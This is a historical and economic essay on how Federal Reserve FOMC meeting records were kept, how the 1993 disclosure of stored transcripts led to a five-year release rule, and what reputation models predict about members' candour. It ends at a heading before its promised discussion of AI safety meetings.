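# Federal Reserve meeting transcripts: how disclosure changed deliberation, and what this predicts for AI safety meetings

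## The Federal Open Market Committee and its records before 1993

In October 1993, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, learned that the staff held transcripts of 17 years of their private meetings. Their discovery offers unusually direct evidence on whether a committee reasons better or worse when its members know that outsiders will read what they said. That question matters to any organisation thinking of opening its internal debates to outside readers, including AI developers.

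### Members, votes and the chair

Congress gave the FOMC its modern form in the Banking Act of 1935. At full strength, the committee has 19 participants. Seven are governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, whom the US president nominates and the Senate approves. The other twelve are the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, whom each bank's directors choose with the Board's approval. All 19 attend and speak, but only twelve vote at a time. The governors and the president of the New York bank always vote, and the other eleven presidents share the remaining four votes in rotation. The presidents of the Chicago and Cleveland banks vote every second year, and the other nine vote every third year (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). They vote mainly on a target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight.

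The chair has one vote, like the other members, but far more influence. In *Come with Me to the FOMC*, a lecture he gave while a governor, Meyer (1998) said that by tradition the chair is always on the winning side and the committee tries to reach a consensus. Unanimous votes were common, one or two dissents were not unusual, and more than two were rare.

Older records support his account. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) used the records of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990 to identify the interest rate each participant wanted. The committee's decision moved almost one for one with the chair's preference and much less with other participants' preferences, least of all with those of non-voting Reserve Bank presidents. They also found that members who voted against a decision had less influence at later meetings, which they interpreted as punishment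 for dissent. The same pattern might appear without punishment if a dissenting member's views were already drifting away from the majority's.

### A meeting under Alan Greenspan

Greenspan chaired the committee from August 1987 to January 2006, so he led meetings both before and after the 1993 disclosure. A normal meeting took one morning. The staff circulated a forecast (the Greenbook) and a paper on policy options (the Bluebook) beforehand. After members approved the minutes of the previous meeting, a New York Fed official reported on financial markets. Board staff then presented the forecast and took questions, mostly from the Reserve Bank presidents, since the governors had attended their own briefing the day before.

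The economic round came next. Each member except Greenspan spoke for about five minutes on the outlook. The presidents usually went first because they brought news from firms in their districts. Many members read from a prepared text or a detailed outline, and Meyer thought the round was more a series of self-contained presentations than a discussion.

After a coffee break, the Board's director of monetary affairs laid out the options, typically a rate cut, no change or a rate rise, and recommended none of them. Greenspan then opened the policy round by arguing for a particular decision, and the others said whether they agreed, could accept it, or objected. They also had to agree on the "bias" of the instruction to the Fed's traders, which signaled which way the rate was more likely to move next. This round was more spontaneous because members were responding to a proposal they had just heard.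 It could be very short when the decision was obvious. The chair then summed up the consensus, and the deputy secretary polled the voters, beginning with the chair.

Hansen and colleagues counted about 5.5 million words in the 149 meetings of Greenspan's tenure. The economic round accounts for half of those words and the policy round for 21 percent. They analyse the rounds separately because an incentive to prepare should show mostly in the economic round, while a wish to conform should show in the policy round, the only one in which the chair states a position to follow.

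Meyer's description may not apply to meetings before 1993. He joined the Board in June 1996, so the colleagues he saw reading from prepared texts already knew that the public would read their words five years later.

Some persuasion also happened outside the meetings. Hansen and colleagues quote Meyer's later recollection that Greenspan used to call on each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Such contacts were easier with governors than with presidents, because the governors share a set of buildings in Washington while the presidents work in twelve different cities.

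### Formal dissent and voiced dissent

A member can disagree in two ways. A formal dissent is a vote against the decision, and it now becomes public within hours. The committee's January 2026 statement, as reposted in Yardeni Research's *FOMC Statements*, named Stephen Miran and Christopher Waller as voting against the decision because they wanted a quarter-point cut. A voiced dissent is a spoken disagreement with the chair's proposal, whether or not the member then votes against it. Only a detailed record of the discussion preserves a voiced dissent and identifies who made it.

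Spoken dissent is much more common than dissenting votes. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used the transcripts of Greenspan's meetings from 1989 to 1997 to record what each speaker in the policy round said about his proposal. Voters objected to his proposed interest rate in 11.8 percent of cases and non-voters in 19.3 percent, but only 7.5 percent of formal votes went against the decision. The article originally put the objections at 28 and 34 percent, and Meade corrected the figures after two other economists alerted her to an error. Voters also objected to the proposed bias 19.1 percent of the time. Because a single vote covered both rate and bias, the rate figures alone understate the gap between spoken and formal dissent.

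Meade offered several explanations and did not choose among them. Members may vote no only when their disagreement is large. They may think that a string of dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve, or that they owe support to the chair, who has to defend the decision before Congress. Or they may speak up to influence the next decision rather than the current one. She also cited research that found a similar pattern on the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40 percent of their private conference votes and 9 percent of official decisions.

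Disagreement that does not appear in the committee's votes can still help forecast economic growth. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, scored the published minutes for such disagreement and added the score to a model that forecasts US growth from 123 public data series. Forecast error fell by about 4 percent over the whole range of outcomes and by nearly 6 percent in the middle of the range. The committee's own statements about the balance of risks did not improve the forecasts. Neither did disagreement scores based on the speakers' words in the transcripts, which cover fewer quarters than the minutes.

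### From private minutes to a five-year rule

For its first three decades, the committee's only published account of its meetings was the Record of Policy Actions, which appeared once a year in an appendix to the Board's annual report. From 1936 on, the committee also kept far fuller minutes for its own use. These were written in the third person and attributed specific views to members by name.

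Todd (2016), in *A Corollary of Accountability*, a history from the Kansas City Reserve Bank, traces how these minutes came out. In 1961 the committee lent its 1960 minutes to a congressional committee under Representative Wright Patman, a lifelong critic of the Fed, on condition that they stay private. Two experts wrote a 74-page digest for Patman, and part of it leaked to the press. When Patman asked in January 1964 for the minutes of 1960 to 1963, the FOMC refused twice. But the second refusal, from Chairman William McChesney Martin, contained a surprise: the Fed would place the minutes of every meeting before 1961 in the National Archives. (The House Committee on Banking, Finance and Urban Affairs' *Maintaining and Making Public Minutes of Federal Reserve Meetings* (1977) has the release stopping a year earlier, at 1959.)

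Martin had raised the idea with his colleagues the month before. He believed that many people misunderstood how the committee worked and that the old minutes would help. Several members feared that publication would inhibit discussion, and they suggested delays of 3 to 25 years. In practice, about five years became the usual delay.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public demand federal records, took effect in 1967 and threatened that lag. The committee responded by splitting the minutes. The Minutes of Actions, a short document listing attendance and decisions, became public after 90 days, along with the Record of Policy Actions. The account of who had argued what went into a separate Memorandum of Discussion, often around 100 pages long, which stayed closed for five years. *Release of unofficial memoranda of discussion for early 1976*, a staff memo by Altmann (1981),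 shows that the five years were counted from the end of the calendar year, so the 1975 volume came out in January 1981 and a member's remarks could stay closed for nearly six years.

The committee's main records, with dates largely from the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, were these:

| Record | Meetings covered | Speakers' names? | When the public could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
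| Record of Policy Actions | 1936–1992 | Mostly not | Annually; after 90 days from 1967, 45 days from 1975, about 30 days from 1976 |
| Detailed minutes | 1936–May 1967 | Yes | Not at all until 1964, then after about five years |
| Minutes of Actions | 1967–1992 | Attendance only | Same schedule as the Record |
| Memorandum of Discussion | June 1967–March 1976 | Yes | After about five years |
| Staff transcripts | March 1976 onwards | Yes, nearly word for word | Not before the 1993 disclosure |
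| Minutes in their present form | 1993 onwards | Mostly not | After the next meeting; after three weeks since December 2004 |

### The Merrill case and the end of the Memorandum

In 1975 David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, asked for the Records and Memoranda of that year's January and February meetings, and sued when the Fed refused. The Fed argued that the law exempted internal agency memoranda from disclosure. The district court and then the court of appeals sided with Merrill. The committee published its instructions to its traders only after the next meeting had replaced them, and this delay counted against the Fed.

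The district court required the committee to release only "segregable facts", meaning non-confidential facts that still make sense without the opinions and deliberations around them, according to *Reasons for Discontinuing Memorandum of Discussion in 1976*, a memo by a Fed official (Bernard, 1992). A subcommittee under Governor Philip Coldwell proposed a shorter Memorandum with the facts and no debate. Chairman Arthur Burns objected that readers in Congress would conclude that the committee did little except look over some data. He also expected further lawsuits for as long as any version of the document existed, and complained about the time the order had taken from him and senior staff. He proposed abolishing the Memorandum and publishing a longer Record sooner.

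Paul Volcker, then president of the New York bank and later chairman, said that he could very easily live without the Memorandum, but he worried that critics might say "we are hiding more than we are revealing". On 18 May 1976 the committee adopted Burns's plan, with only Coldwell voting against. The new Record came out faster, after about a month, but it replaced names with phrases such as "a number of members felt". Todd compares the 31-page Record of the January 1977 meeting with the 123-page Memorandum of a year earlier.

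The committee said publicly that the Memorandum's benefits did not justify its cost. In a July 1976 letter to Congress, which Broida (1976) circulated to the members, Burns added that hardly anyone used it and that only two committee chairmen had complained about its end. Cost alone is not a very convincing explanation, since a staff estimate put it at $64,000 a year and Burns's own recommendation to the committee had dwelt on the court order. The legal danger receded after the Supreme Court set aside the ruling in 1979 and the district court found for the committee in 1981, but the committee did not resume the Memorandum.

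Members of Congress tried to bring it back with bills in 1977, 1979, 1981 and 1983, none of which passed both chambers. At the 1977 hearing, Representative Parren Mitchell asked whether knowing that their names will appear beside their positions makes members more accountable or inhibits "the free flow of ideas". Fed officials bargained over the release lag and legal protection against earlier disclosure rather than rejecting an attributed record outright. Burns told Congress that a three-year lag would inhibit members and that he would prefer the old lag of five years. Volcker said in 1983 that frank discussion needed a lag of at least about four years.

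### The transcripts in the drawers

The staff taped each meeting and transcribed the tape to help them write it up. Todd thinks this practice began in late 1973 or early 1974. Until 1976 the staff treated the transcripts as working papers and did not keep them. Then Burns, unsure that the Memorandum had ended for good, reportedly told the staff to save them in case the committee ever had to produce Memoranda for past meetings. This part of the story rests on conversations that another researcher gathered much later, but it fits the surviving files. The oldest transcript is from the meeting of 29 March 1976, where Burns began his case against the Memorandum.

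No one later reversed the order. Stephen Axilrod, the Fed's senior monetary policy official until 1986, recalled trying to get permission to destroy the transcripts. No one would give it, because President Nixon's White House tapes had made destroying government recordings notorious. The staff kept recording over the tapes and filing the transcripts, which ended up in four locked drawers near Greenspan's office. Until the disclosure of October 1993, at least some members believed that only the published documents survived.

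### Secrecy that was only 17 years old

The secrecy that ended in 1993 had replaced a rule much like the one that followed it. Before 1964, members had little reason to expect any account of their meetings to be published. For about twelve years after that, they debated interest rates under a rule that opened the Memorandum, a detailed account of each meeting with their names in it, to anyone after about five years. The Memorandum paraphrased what members said, and the staff circulated it for comment before the committee voted to accept it, so members could correct how their remarks read. Burns, who had chaired the committee under that rule, was willing to return to it if the law ruled out earlier release.

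The 1976 decision is therefore a second natural test, in the opposite direction. If members hold back when they expect to be read, they should have spoken more freely once the Memorandum was gone. No published study appears to have made that comparison. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, start in 1978, which is too late. Howes and colleagues cover the right years but treat 1966 to 1990 as one candid period. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, use data from 1970 to 2008 and split them at 1993 into an opaque regime and a transparent one. They treat the opaque regime as one in which members believed their deliberations would stay secret, which is not true of its first six years.

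A comparison would be difficult in any case. *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014) counted formal dissents from 1936 to 2013 and found a sharp rise in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Secrecy could explain the rise if it led members to speak more freely, but so could the unusually high inflation and unemployment of those years, or the arrival of two new chairmen between 1978 and 1979. Howes and colleagues found that who was chairman predicted formal dissent better than anything else they measured. Voiced dissent is also hard to compare, because the evidence before 1976 is a paraphrase that the members had approved, and the evidence afterwards is a raw typescript that they did not know existed.

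## How the transcripts came to light and the five-year rule was adopted, 1993–1995

Henry Gonzalez, a Texas Democrat, became chairman of the House Banking Committee in 1989 and used the position to attack the Fed's secrecy. He had criticised the Fed throughout his time in the House and had tried to impeach its chairman, Paul Volcker, in 1985. The loss of the Memorandum of Discussion particularly troubled him, and he did not yet know about the transcripts.

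### Gonzalez's bill and the leaks

The FOMC was under pressure from Congress before the transcripts became an issue. An attendance note in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of November 17, 1992* shows that members were discussing a congressional request for more detailed and prompt reports. Gonzalez then proposed a much broader bill, which Fed staff were reviewing by 6 January 1993, according to the index of the Federal Reserve's *1993 Memos*. Among other things, he wanted the US president to appoint the heads of the Reserve Banks and outside auditors to examine the Fed. He also wanted minutes released within a week of each meeting, and videotapes and full transcripts after about 60 days. Greenspan answered that with such a short delay, the real decisions would be made in private phone calls, as Cornwell (1993) reported in *Nervous Greenspan may be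 forced to reveal Fed secrets*.

The bill had little chance of passing. President Clinton wrote to Gonzalez in September 1993 that it could undermine market confidence in the Fed, and influential House Democrats agreed. But Gonzalez could hold hearings and subpoena documents without a new law.

Leaks had also made the committee's secrecy harder to defend. The committee announced its decisions about six weeks after each meeting, but between March 1989 and May 1993 the Wall Street Journal reported a third of them within a week. Some of these reports described the discussion in detail. Greenspan thought reporters had worked out some decisions from members' public remarks, but Todd notes that Governor Wayne Angell admitted an official had made at least one "slip" while talking to a Journal reporter.

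Gonzalez called all the governors and presidents to testify in October 1993. He asked each of them about the leaks, any notes they took, and any notes or records they knew others were making. Anyone who knew about the transcripts had to mention them to answer the last question fully.

### October 1993

Greenspan held a conference call on 5 October to go over his planned answers. He said he would describe how the secretariat, the staff who keep the committee's records, taped and transcribed the meetings. He added that his answer would reveal that "raw materials" for writing Memoranda still existed for a number of past years. No one pursued this point. The members instead discussed whether to bring back the Memorandum, and many of them opposed doing so.

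On a second call, on 15 October, he was much plainer. He told them "the main problem that we have" was a set of raw transcripts going back more than ten years. Silas Keehn, president of the Chicago bank, said he would have to rewrite his prepared testimony. Edward Boehne of the Philadelphia bank had attended FOMC meetings as a staff member in the mid-1970s and had believed that the staff reused the tapes and kept no transcripts. He said the rules had turned out to be different from the ones members thought they had been following for about 15 years, and that nobody could tell whether members would have spoken differently had they known.

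The members agreed that Greenspan would bring up the transcripts in his opening statement to the House Banking Committee on 19 October. He did so briefly, without saying that they went back to 1976. He said that the staff prepared an unedited transcript from the tapes, that generally only those who wrote the minutes saw it, and that the secretariat kept these documents "under lock and key".

The questions that followed were mostly about tapes. Gonzalez asked which tapes still existed, and Greenspan explained that the staff recorded over them. Representative Maurice Hinchey of New York asked whether this meant no permanent record survived "in that way". Greenspan confirmed there was no permanent electronic record and added that "we obviously do have rough notes". The next day's Wall Street Journal mentioned the transcripts in one sentence near the end of a story on page 16.

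Two days after the hearing, Gonzalez wrote to Greenspan to ask about tapes, unedited transcripts and any other records. On 22 October, a newsletter called Wires Washington reported that a nearly complete set of verbatim transcripts existed, going back to Arthur Burns's time as chairman. Its author, Christopher Whalen, was a former analyst at the New York Fed. David Lindsey, a Fed official who took part in the internal discussions, wrote a history of the committee's communications in 2003. Todd draws on that history and reports Lindsey's view that the transcripts became a serious issue only after this article.

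Gonzalez wrote to Greenspan again on 22 October, asking him not to destroy any records. The same day, Jerry Jordan, president of the Cleveland bank, gave Gonzalez's investigators notes that one of his economists had taken of the 15 October call. On 26 October Gonzalez announced an inquiry into whether the Fed had tried to mislead Congress and accused it of "a code of silence". This time newspapers across the country put the story on their front pages.

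### Who knew before October 1993

The committee's taping of its meetings was not a secret. Burns had told Representative Wright Patman about it in an April 1975 letter, adding that the staff disposed of the materials once they had served their purpose. But most committee members did not know in 1993 that the staff had been keeping the transcripts since 1976. Their knowledge matters because the later studies treat the disclosure as a surprise.

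There is good evidence that the presidents were surprised, because the record of the call includes Keehn's and Boehne's reactions. The evidence is weaker for the governors. Todd thinks some of them had known for years that the transcripts existed, and Whalen's unnamed source said Angell used old ones to prepare for meetings. If some governors did know, a study that counts every member as surprised will probably understate the effect of the disclosure. But even these governors learned something new that autumn, because knowing that the transcripts existed did not mean expecting the public to read them. Angell had little time to change his behaviour, since his term ended in January 1994.

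Greenspan gave more than one account of when he learned about the transcripts. On the 15 October call he said he had found out about a year earlier, "in a sort of indirect way", and had assumed that everyone else knew. In his 2007 memoir he wrote that he learned of the complete set only while preparing for Gonzalez's hearing. The first account seems more reliable because he gave it at the time and it was less convenient for him. It would mean he found out in autumn 1992, when the committee was discussing Congress's request for fuller reports.

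A staff memo from those months shows how little members could have learned from official papers. In December 1992 Bernard explained to the committee why it had given up the Memorandum in 1976. The file the Fed released in 2023 contains two versions of the memo, and neither mentions the stored transcripts. In one, Bernard wrote that "no official record" existed of the committee's discussions in the spring of 1976. The staff had transcripts of those discussions, but he may have chosen the word "official" deliberately.

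### The meeting of 16 November 1993

By mid-November the committee had two decisions to make: what to do with the old transcripts, and what record to keep of future meetings. In staff memos of 12 November, Mattingly and Kohn (1993), in *Public Release of Information About FOMC Meetings*, set out the law and the options. Virgil Mattingly was the Fed's general counsel and Donald Kohn was the committee's secretary. They listed four options for each decision:

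| Meetings | Record to be released | Release lag | Tapes and raw transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Transcripts, edited or not | 30 years | Go to the National Archives |
| Past | Unedited transcripts | 10 to 15 years | Kept |
| Past | Lightly edited transcripts | 3 to 10 years | Raw transcripts discarded |
| Past | New Memoranda written from the transcripts | 3 to 5 years | Raw transcripts discarded |
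| Future | Current minutes only | Until after the next meeting | No taping |
| Future | Fuller minutes giving each member's policy position | Not specified | No taping |
| Future | Current minutes plus a Memorandum | 3 to 5 years for the Memorandum | Discarded after approval |
| Future | Current minutes plus a lightly edited transcript | 3 to 5 years or longer for the transcript | Discarded after approval |

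Half of these options involved throwing away the raw transcripts. Mattingly had already suggested a similar plan in October, under which the staff would write new Memoranda for every meeting since 1976 and then dispose of each transcript. Thomas Hoenig, president of the Kansas City bank, had doubted that this would satisfy anyone now that people knew the transcripts existed.

The law also made it difficult to destroy the transcripts. Under the Federal Records Act, an agency can destroy records only with the approval of the Archivist of the United States, who must first ask for public comment. The National Archives had told the Fed in writing that the transcripts appeared to be records under the Act, and recommended keeping them. One Archives official tentatively suggested that the Fed might treat raw transcripts as drafts and discard them once an edited version preserved all the substance.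 But the Archives had already ruled that other agencies must permanently keep the recordings they make under the Government in the Sunshine Act, the open-meetings law. Destroying the files during a congressional inquiry would also have looked terrible.

The Fed therefore had to decide how long it could withhold the transcripts. The Clinton administration had made withholding them harder on 4 October, the day before Greenspan's first call, by narrowing the use of the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal deliberations. Until then, the Justice Department had defended an agency in court if the agency had a "substantial legal basis" for withholding a document. Now it would do so only if the agency could foresee that release would cause harm. By 12 November the Fed had six requests for the transcripts, according to Mattingly and Kohn, while Todd counts ten.

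After talking to a Justice Department official, Mattingly expected the department to defend withholding recent transcripts. He was less sure about older ones, because the official had remarked that 17-year-old deliberations might not be sensitive. The committee had also released the Memorandum after five years, so a requester could argue that it had already accepted five years as long enough. Mattingly thought the differences between a raw transcript and a Memorandum might justify a longer lag, but he could not promise that this argument would work.

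Even if the Fed won in court, Gonzalez's committee could subpoena the transcripts and publish them itself, so Greenspan told the members that their choices were "extraordinarily limited". He thought that the Justice Department would easily support a five-year delay and that a ten-year one was riskier.

Some members objected strongly to any release. Governor Lawrence Lindsey thought it tragic that a change of rules could expose people who had believed they were speaking privately. He wanted the transcripts never to be released, or else to be held for 30 years, and called five years his "26th choice". Robert Black, a former president of the Richmond bank and one of the people Lindsey wanted to protect, told the Washington Post that he did not fear what the transcripts would show. In the end the committee agreed to release the old transcripts after five years.

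Members found it harder to agree on how to record future meetings. They divided evenly between lightly edited transcripts, a revived Memorandum, and fuller minutes that would say who had supported which position. Supporters of the Memorandum argued that it would inform readers better than a transcript because it covered the main points without stray remarks. Greenspan suggested reviving it with a lag of only three years, since members would now know in advance that the public would read their views.

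He then said that they first had to decide whether to turn off the tape recorder. Without a tape there could be no transcript. He advised against turning it off at that moment, and Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis bank, had already warned that doing so would make the committee look less open just when it was trying to look more open. After more than three and a half hours, they put off the decision on future records and left the tape running.

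According to Todd, members chose a five-year lag mainly because Greenspan and others believed it was the longest period the Justice Department would defend. Several members thought three years would be enough, so the five-year lag was not an estimate of how long members need to speak freely.

The delay also affects what the disclosure can show. From mid-November 1993, members knew that their meetings were being recorded and that their predecessors' words would be released after five years. They had good reason to expect the same for their own words, but no rule required it until 1995, so for over a year they were responding to a release that was only likely.

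### Was Congress misled?

Greenspan told Gonzalez that the Fed would release transcripts more than five years old, starting with those from 1988, after staff had corrected obvious errors and removed confidential information about businesses, individuals and foreign central banks. Gonzalez called this "wholly inadequate". He also revealed that he had the notes from Cleveland, which he said showed Fed officials discussing how to evade full disclosure. In December he compared the Fed's conduct to Watergate. Greenspan replied on 16 December that the record "obviously shows" that he had told the House committee about the transcripts.

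The Fed then let congressional staff from both parties listen to the tape of the 15 October call. On 27 January 1994 Gonzalez's committee published a report, *The Federal Reserve's 17-Year Secret*, which quoted from the call and still argued that officials had worked together to mislead Congress. The report also disclosed that his investigators had found 3,000 pages of transcripts from 1976 to 1978 in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Boehne, by contrast, later told his colleagues that the tape had been useful because it showed there had been no conspiracy.

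Some of the charges against the Fed were overstated. The Texas Observer (1994) reported that 16 officials testified on 19 October and that none disclosed that the tapes existed, but Greenspan described both the tapes and the transcripts in his opening statement. *Fed's Secretive Decisions Need 'Sunshine'*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor on 28 October, alleged that some presidents on the call had recommended "stonewalling" because they had already denied in writing that tapes or transcripts existed. Several of its passages match Whalen's newsletter almost word for word, so he probably wrote both, and the article is not independent support for his story.

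Gonzalez had a better case on what Greenspan left out. Four days before the hearing, Greenspan had told his colleagues that the main problem was a store of transcripts covering more than ten years. He told Congress that the staff prepared a transcript after each meeting, which a listener could easily take to mean a working paper that the staff soon threw away. When Hinchey asked about permanent records, Greenspan spoke of "rough notes". Anna Schwartz, an economist who also testified, told The Christian Science Monitor that she could not tell whether he meant old transcripts or the notes made after each meeting. The fairest reading is that Greenspan's statements were accurate and disclosed that transcripts existed, but did not make clear that the Fed had kept 17 years of them, which was the fact that mattered most to Gonzalez.

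*Alan Greenspan's Death is a Chance to Remember the Heroism* (2026), from the newsletter Notes on the Crises, uses internal memos, some obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, to argue that the Fed resisted releasing the transcripts even after five years and might never have published them without Gonzalez. Robert Auerbach, one of Gonzalez's investigators, went further and called the affair the "17 year lie". The November 1993 memos support the claim that the Fed was reluctant, since the first option on the staff's list was to release nothing for 30 years, but they do not show that Greenspan intended to deceive Congress. On the 15 October call, before any newspaper had the story, the members had agreed that he should bring up the transcripts himself.

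### First releases and the formal rule

On 4 February 1994 the committee raised interest rates for the first time since early 1989, and Greenspan announced the decision the same day. It was the committee's first immediate statement of this kind, and it set a precedent. The press largely lost interest in the transcripts, and Gonzalez lost much of his support.

This announcement complicates any before-and-after comparison. Within four months, members had learned that the public would probably read their words in about five years, and had also begun to announce their decisions immediately. The economy was changing too, and interest rates began a series of increases after a long period of falling or holding steady. The Fed was also under political pressure. Some outsiders suspected that it would delay a rate rise to placate Democrats in Congress, while some members suggested in December that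 an early rise would show that the dispute had not distracted them. Greenspan told them to keep the rate decision separate from the dispute.

The Fed released the first transcripts, about 350 pages from the second half of 1988, in early March 1994. It released another 600 pages in July, covering the stock market crash of October 1987. The staff had trouble preparing transcripts of some 1988 meetings because faulty recording equipment had left "a garbled mess", according to one description. The Wall Street Journal concluded that the meetings were little more mysterious than a group of people sitting around talking about the economy.

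In August 1994 a subcommittee recommended that the committee continue taping its meetings and release transcripts after five years. Alan Blinder, the Fed's new vice chairman, presented the proposal at the first meeting of 1995. He argued that an independent central bank owes the public an account of what it does and why. Pressure from Congress was another reason to agree. Republicans had won the House in November 1994, and Jim Leach of Iowa had replaced Gonzalez as chairman of the Banking Committee. Congressional staff had told the Fed that a bill to require publication was being held back only because Leach believed the Fed would deal with the matter itself.

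By then, members had few objections left and spent much of the discussion on details such as how to review future transcripts. Greenspan wondered whether they should tape only discussions of monetary policy, which would have left out calls like the one on 15 October 1993. The committee adopted the five-year rule, and the Fed announced it on 2 February 1995 in *Formal disclosure procedures of Federal Open Market Committee policy decisions*. Gonzalez called it a victory and said he would reintroduce his bill calling for videotapes.

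The staff also changed how they produced the transcripts. According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, starting with the 1994 meetings they prepared each transcript from the recording soon after the meeting and lightly edited the speakers' words. For most earlier meetings, they had only the old typescripts. Anyone who counts words or phrases before and after the disclosure is therefore comparing texts produced in somewhat different ways.

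In practice the lag is often closer to six years than five, because the Fed releases each calendar year's transcripts together, as it did with the Memorandum, and has no fixed release date. For example, it published the 2009 transcripts in March 2015, more than six years after the January 2009 meeting.

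## What theories of reputation predict, and how a laboratory experiment tested them

At the hearing of 19 October 1993, Greenspan argued mainly against Gonzalez's bill and its 60-day release lag (Federal Reserve 1993). He said that if members had to worry about their half-formed ideas becoming public, the record would be "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also said they would settle matters one-on-one before the meeting, or arrive with positions that no argument could change.

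His colleagues expected much the same. Vice Chairman David Mullins warned that people who "speak to the record rather than to each other" settle too quickly on the status quo. Governor Susan Phillips thought many members would feel able to speak only from prepared statements, and Wayne Angell expected them to challenge each other less. They were all arguing against a bill, and they offered little evidence beyond their own experience of meetings. They were also mostly discussing release within weeks. Greenspan said a delay would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, but he was thinking of remarks that might unsettle financial markets, and five-year-old remarks seldom do that.

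Supporters of openness claim the opposite, that officials work harder when the public can see what they do. Hansen and colleagues quote a similar statement from the European Central Bank, then the least open of the large central banks.

Economists can derive both claims from the assumption that members care what outsiders conclude about their ability. They call this motive career concerns. A member with a good reputation may get a better job later, or may enjoy being regarded as an expert. The predictions differ because the models rest on different assumptions about what members know and what outsiders can see.

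### Why members might work harder

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled a worker whose employer does not pay directly for good results. Good results still raise the worker's future wages, because they raise other people's estimate of the worker's ability. Results depend on ability, effort and luck, but outsiders see only the results. They allow for the effort they expect, so that effort does not make the worker look more able than he or she is, but a worker who made less effort would look less able.

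Suppose the worker does slightly better this year. Outsiders will combine this year's result with everything else they know, so its influence on their opinion shrinks as they see more results. After s years, its weight is h_ε / (h_t + s·h_ε). Here h_t is how precisely outsiders already know the worker's ability, and h_ε is how clearly a year's results reveal it. The worker keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more equals the total future benefit:

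marginal cost of effort = sum over s = 1, 2, 3, … of β^s · h_ε / (h_t + s·h_ε)

The discount factor β is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now, so with β = 0.9, next year's benefit is worth 90 percent as much. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some errors in Holmstrom's mathematics and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

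Publishing transcripts raises h_ε, because outsiders can judge each member's contribution instead of only the committee's decision. Every term in the sum then increases, and so does effort, which for an FOMC member mostly means studying the economy between meetings. This increase in effort is called the discipline effect.

The five-year release lag weakens this incentive but does not remove it. With an annual discount factor of β = 0.9, a gain in reputation that arrives in five years is worth 59 percent (0.9^5) of the same gain today. Members who expect to retire within five years have less to gain, unless they care about their reputation for its own sake.

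### Do newcomers respond more?

Outsiders know less about newcomers, so newcomers have more reason to impress them. Hansen and colleagues use experience as a measure of career concerns. They infer from Holmstrom's formula that greater transparency will also increase newcomers' effort more than veterans'. This holds only over a certain range, although they say it is clearly true.

When h_ε rises slightly, the term for year s increases at the rate β^s · h_t / (h_t + s·h_ε)². This rate falls with h_t if h_t is larger than s·h_ε, so the people whom outsiders know less well respond more, as Hansen and colleagues assume. If h_t is smaller than s·h_ε, the rate rises with h_t and those people respond less, because outsiders who know almost nothing about someone will base their opinion on whatever evidence they get, even if it is poor, and better evidence then changes the person's incentives very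 little.

To illustrate both cases, suppose β is 0.9, only the next three years count, and transparency doubles h_ε from 1 to 2. Suppose also that the marginal cost of effort equals the amount of effort, so the formula gives effort directly.

| Person | h_t | Effort before | Effort after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unknown | 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 0.05 |
| Newcomer with some record | 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
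| Veteran | 16 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The newcomer's effort rises about twice as much as the veteran's, and the almost unknown person's rises least. Counting all later years as well does not change this order. In percentage terms, though, the veteran's effort rises more than the newcomer's (81 percent against 55 percent).

New FOMC members usually arrive after long careers in economics, banking or the Fed itself, so they are probably closer to the table's "newcomer" than to its "unknown". No one can observe h_t directly, so a finding that newer members changed less after 1993 would not refute Holmstrom's model, although a finding that they changed more would fit it.

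### Why members might agree with each other

The models of conformity are about what members say rather than how hard they work. Hansen and colleagues trace the idea to a 1990 article by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, who showed that people unsure of their own ability tend to copy others to avoid being wrong alone.

In a simple example, two committee members must each recommend either raising interest rates or holding them, and each choice is equally likely to be right. Each member has a 50 percent chance of being able, and neither knows whether he or she is. An able member always sees the right answer, while a less able one is right half the time, by luck.

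Two able members always agree, while any other pair agrees only half the time, so overall they agree in five cases out of eight. An outsider should put each member's chance of being able at 3/5 after hearing them agree, and at 1/3 after hearing them disagree. Disagreement makes both members look worse because it rules out that both are able.

Now suppose the first member recommends a rise and the second privately favours holding. If the second member says so, his or her reputation falls to 1/3. Agreeing is better, even after outsiders realise that the second member always agrees, because they then learn nothing from the agreement and that member's reputation stays at 1/2.

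The committee loses information when this happens. Two honest members who agree are right 90 percent of the time, and when they disagree, each answer is equally likely to be right. A committee that wanted to be at least 80 percent sure before raising rates could therefore act on honest agreement and wait otherwise. If the second member always agrees with the first, the committee can't tell whether the second member privately disagrees, and it can be only 75 percent sure.

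Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, studied committees whose members want both to make a good decision and to appear well informed. They found that such committees present a united front to the public, and that concern for reputation makes an unconventional decision more attractive.

The two-member example suggests why. Suppose a rate rise would be unusual, so that the committee makes one only if both members favour it, and outsiders see only the decision. If the committee raises rates, outsiders can infer that the members agreed, which puts each member's chance of being able at 3/5. If it holds rates, the members may have disagreed, and the chance falls to 5/11. Members who disagree are therefore tempted to raise rates anyway. So secrecy can distort decisions too, and publishing the discussion changes how members are tempted to distort them. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007),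 in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, add that members who must publish transcripts will organise pre-meetings.

Even when meetings are secret, members' colleagues hear what they say and judge them. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) presents a later model that includes this reputation among colleagues.

### Seeing the decision and seeing how it turned out

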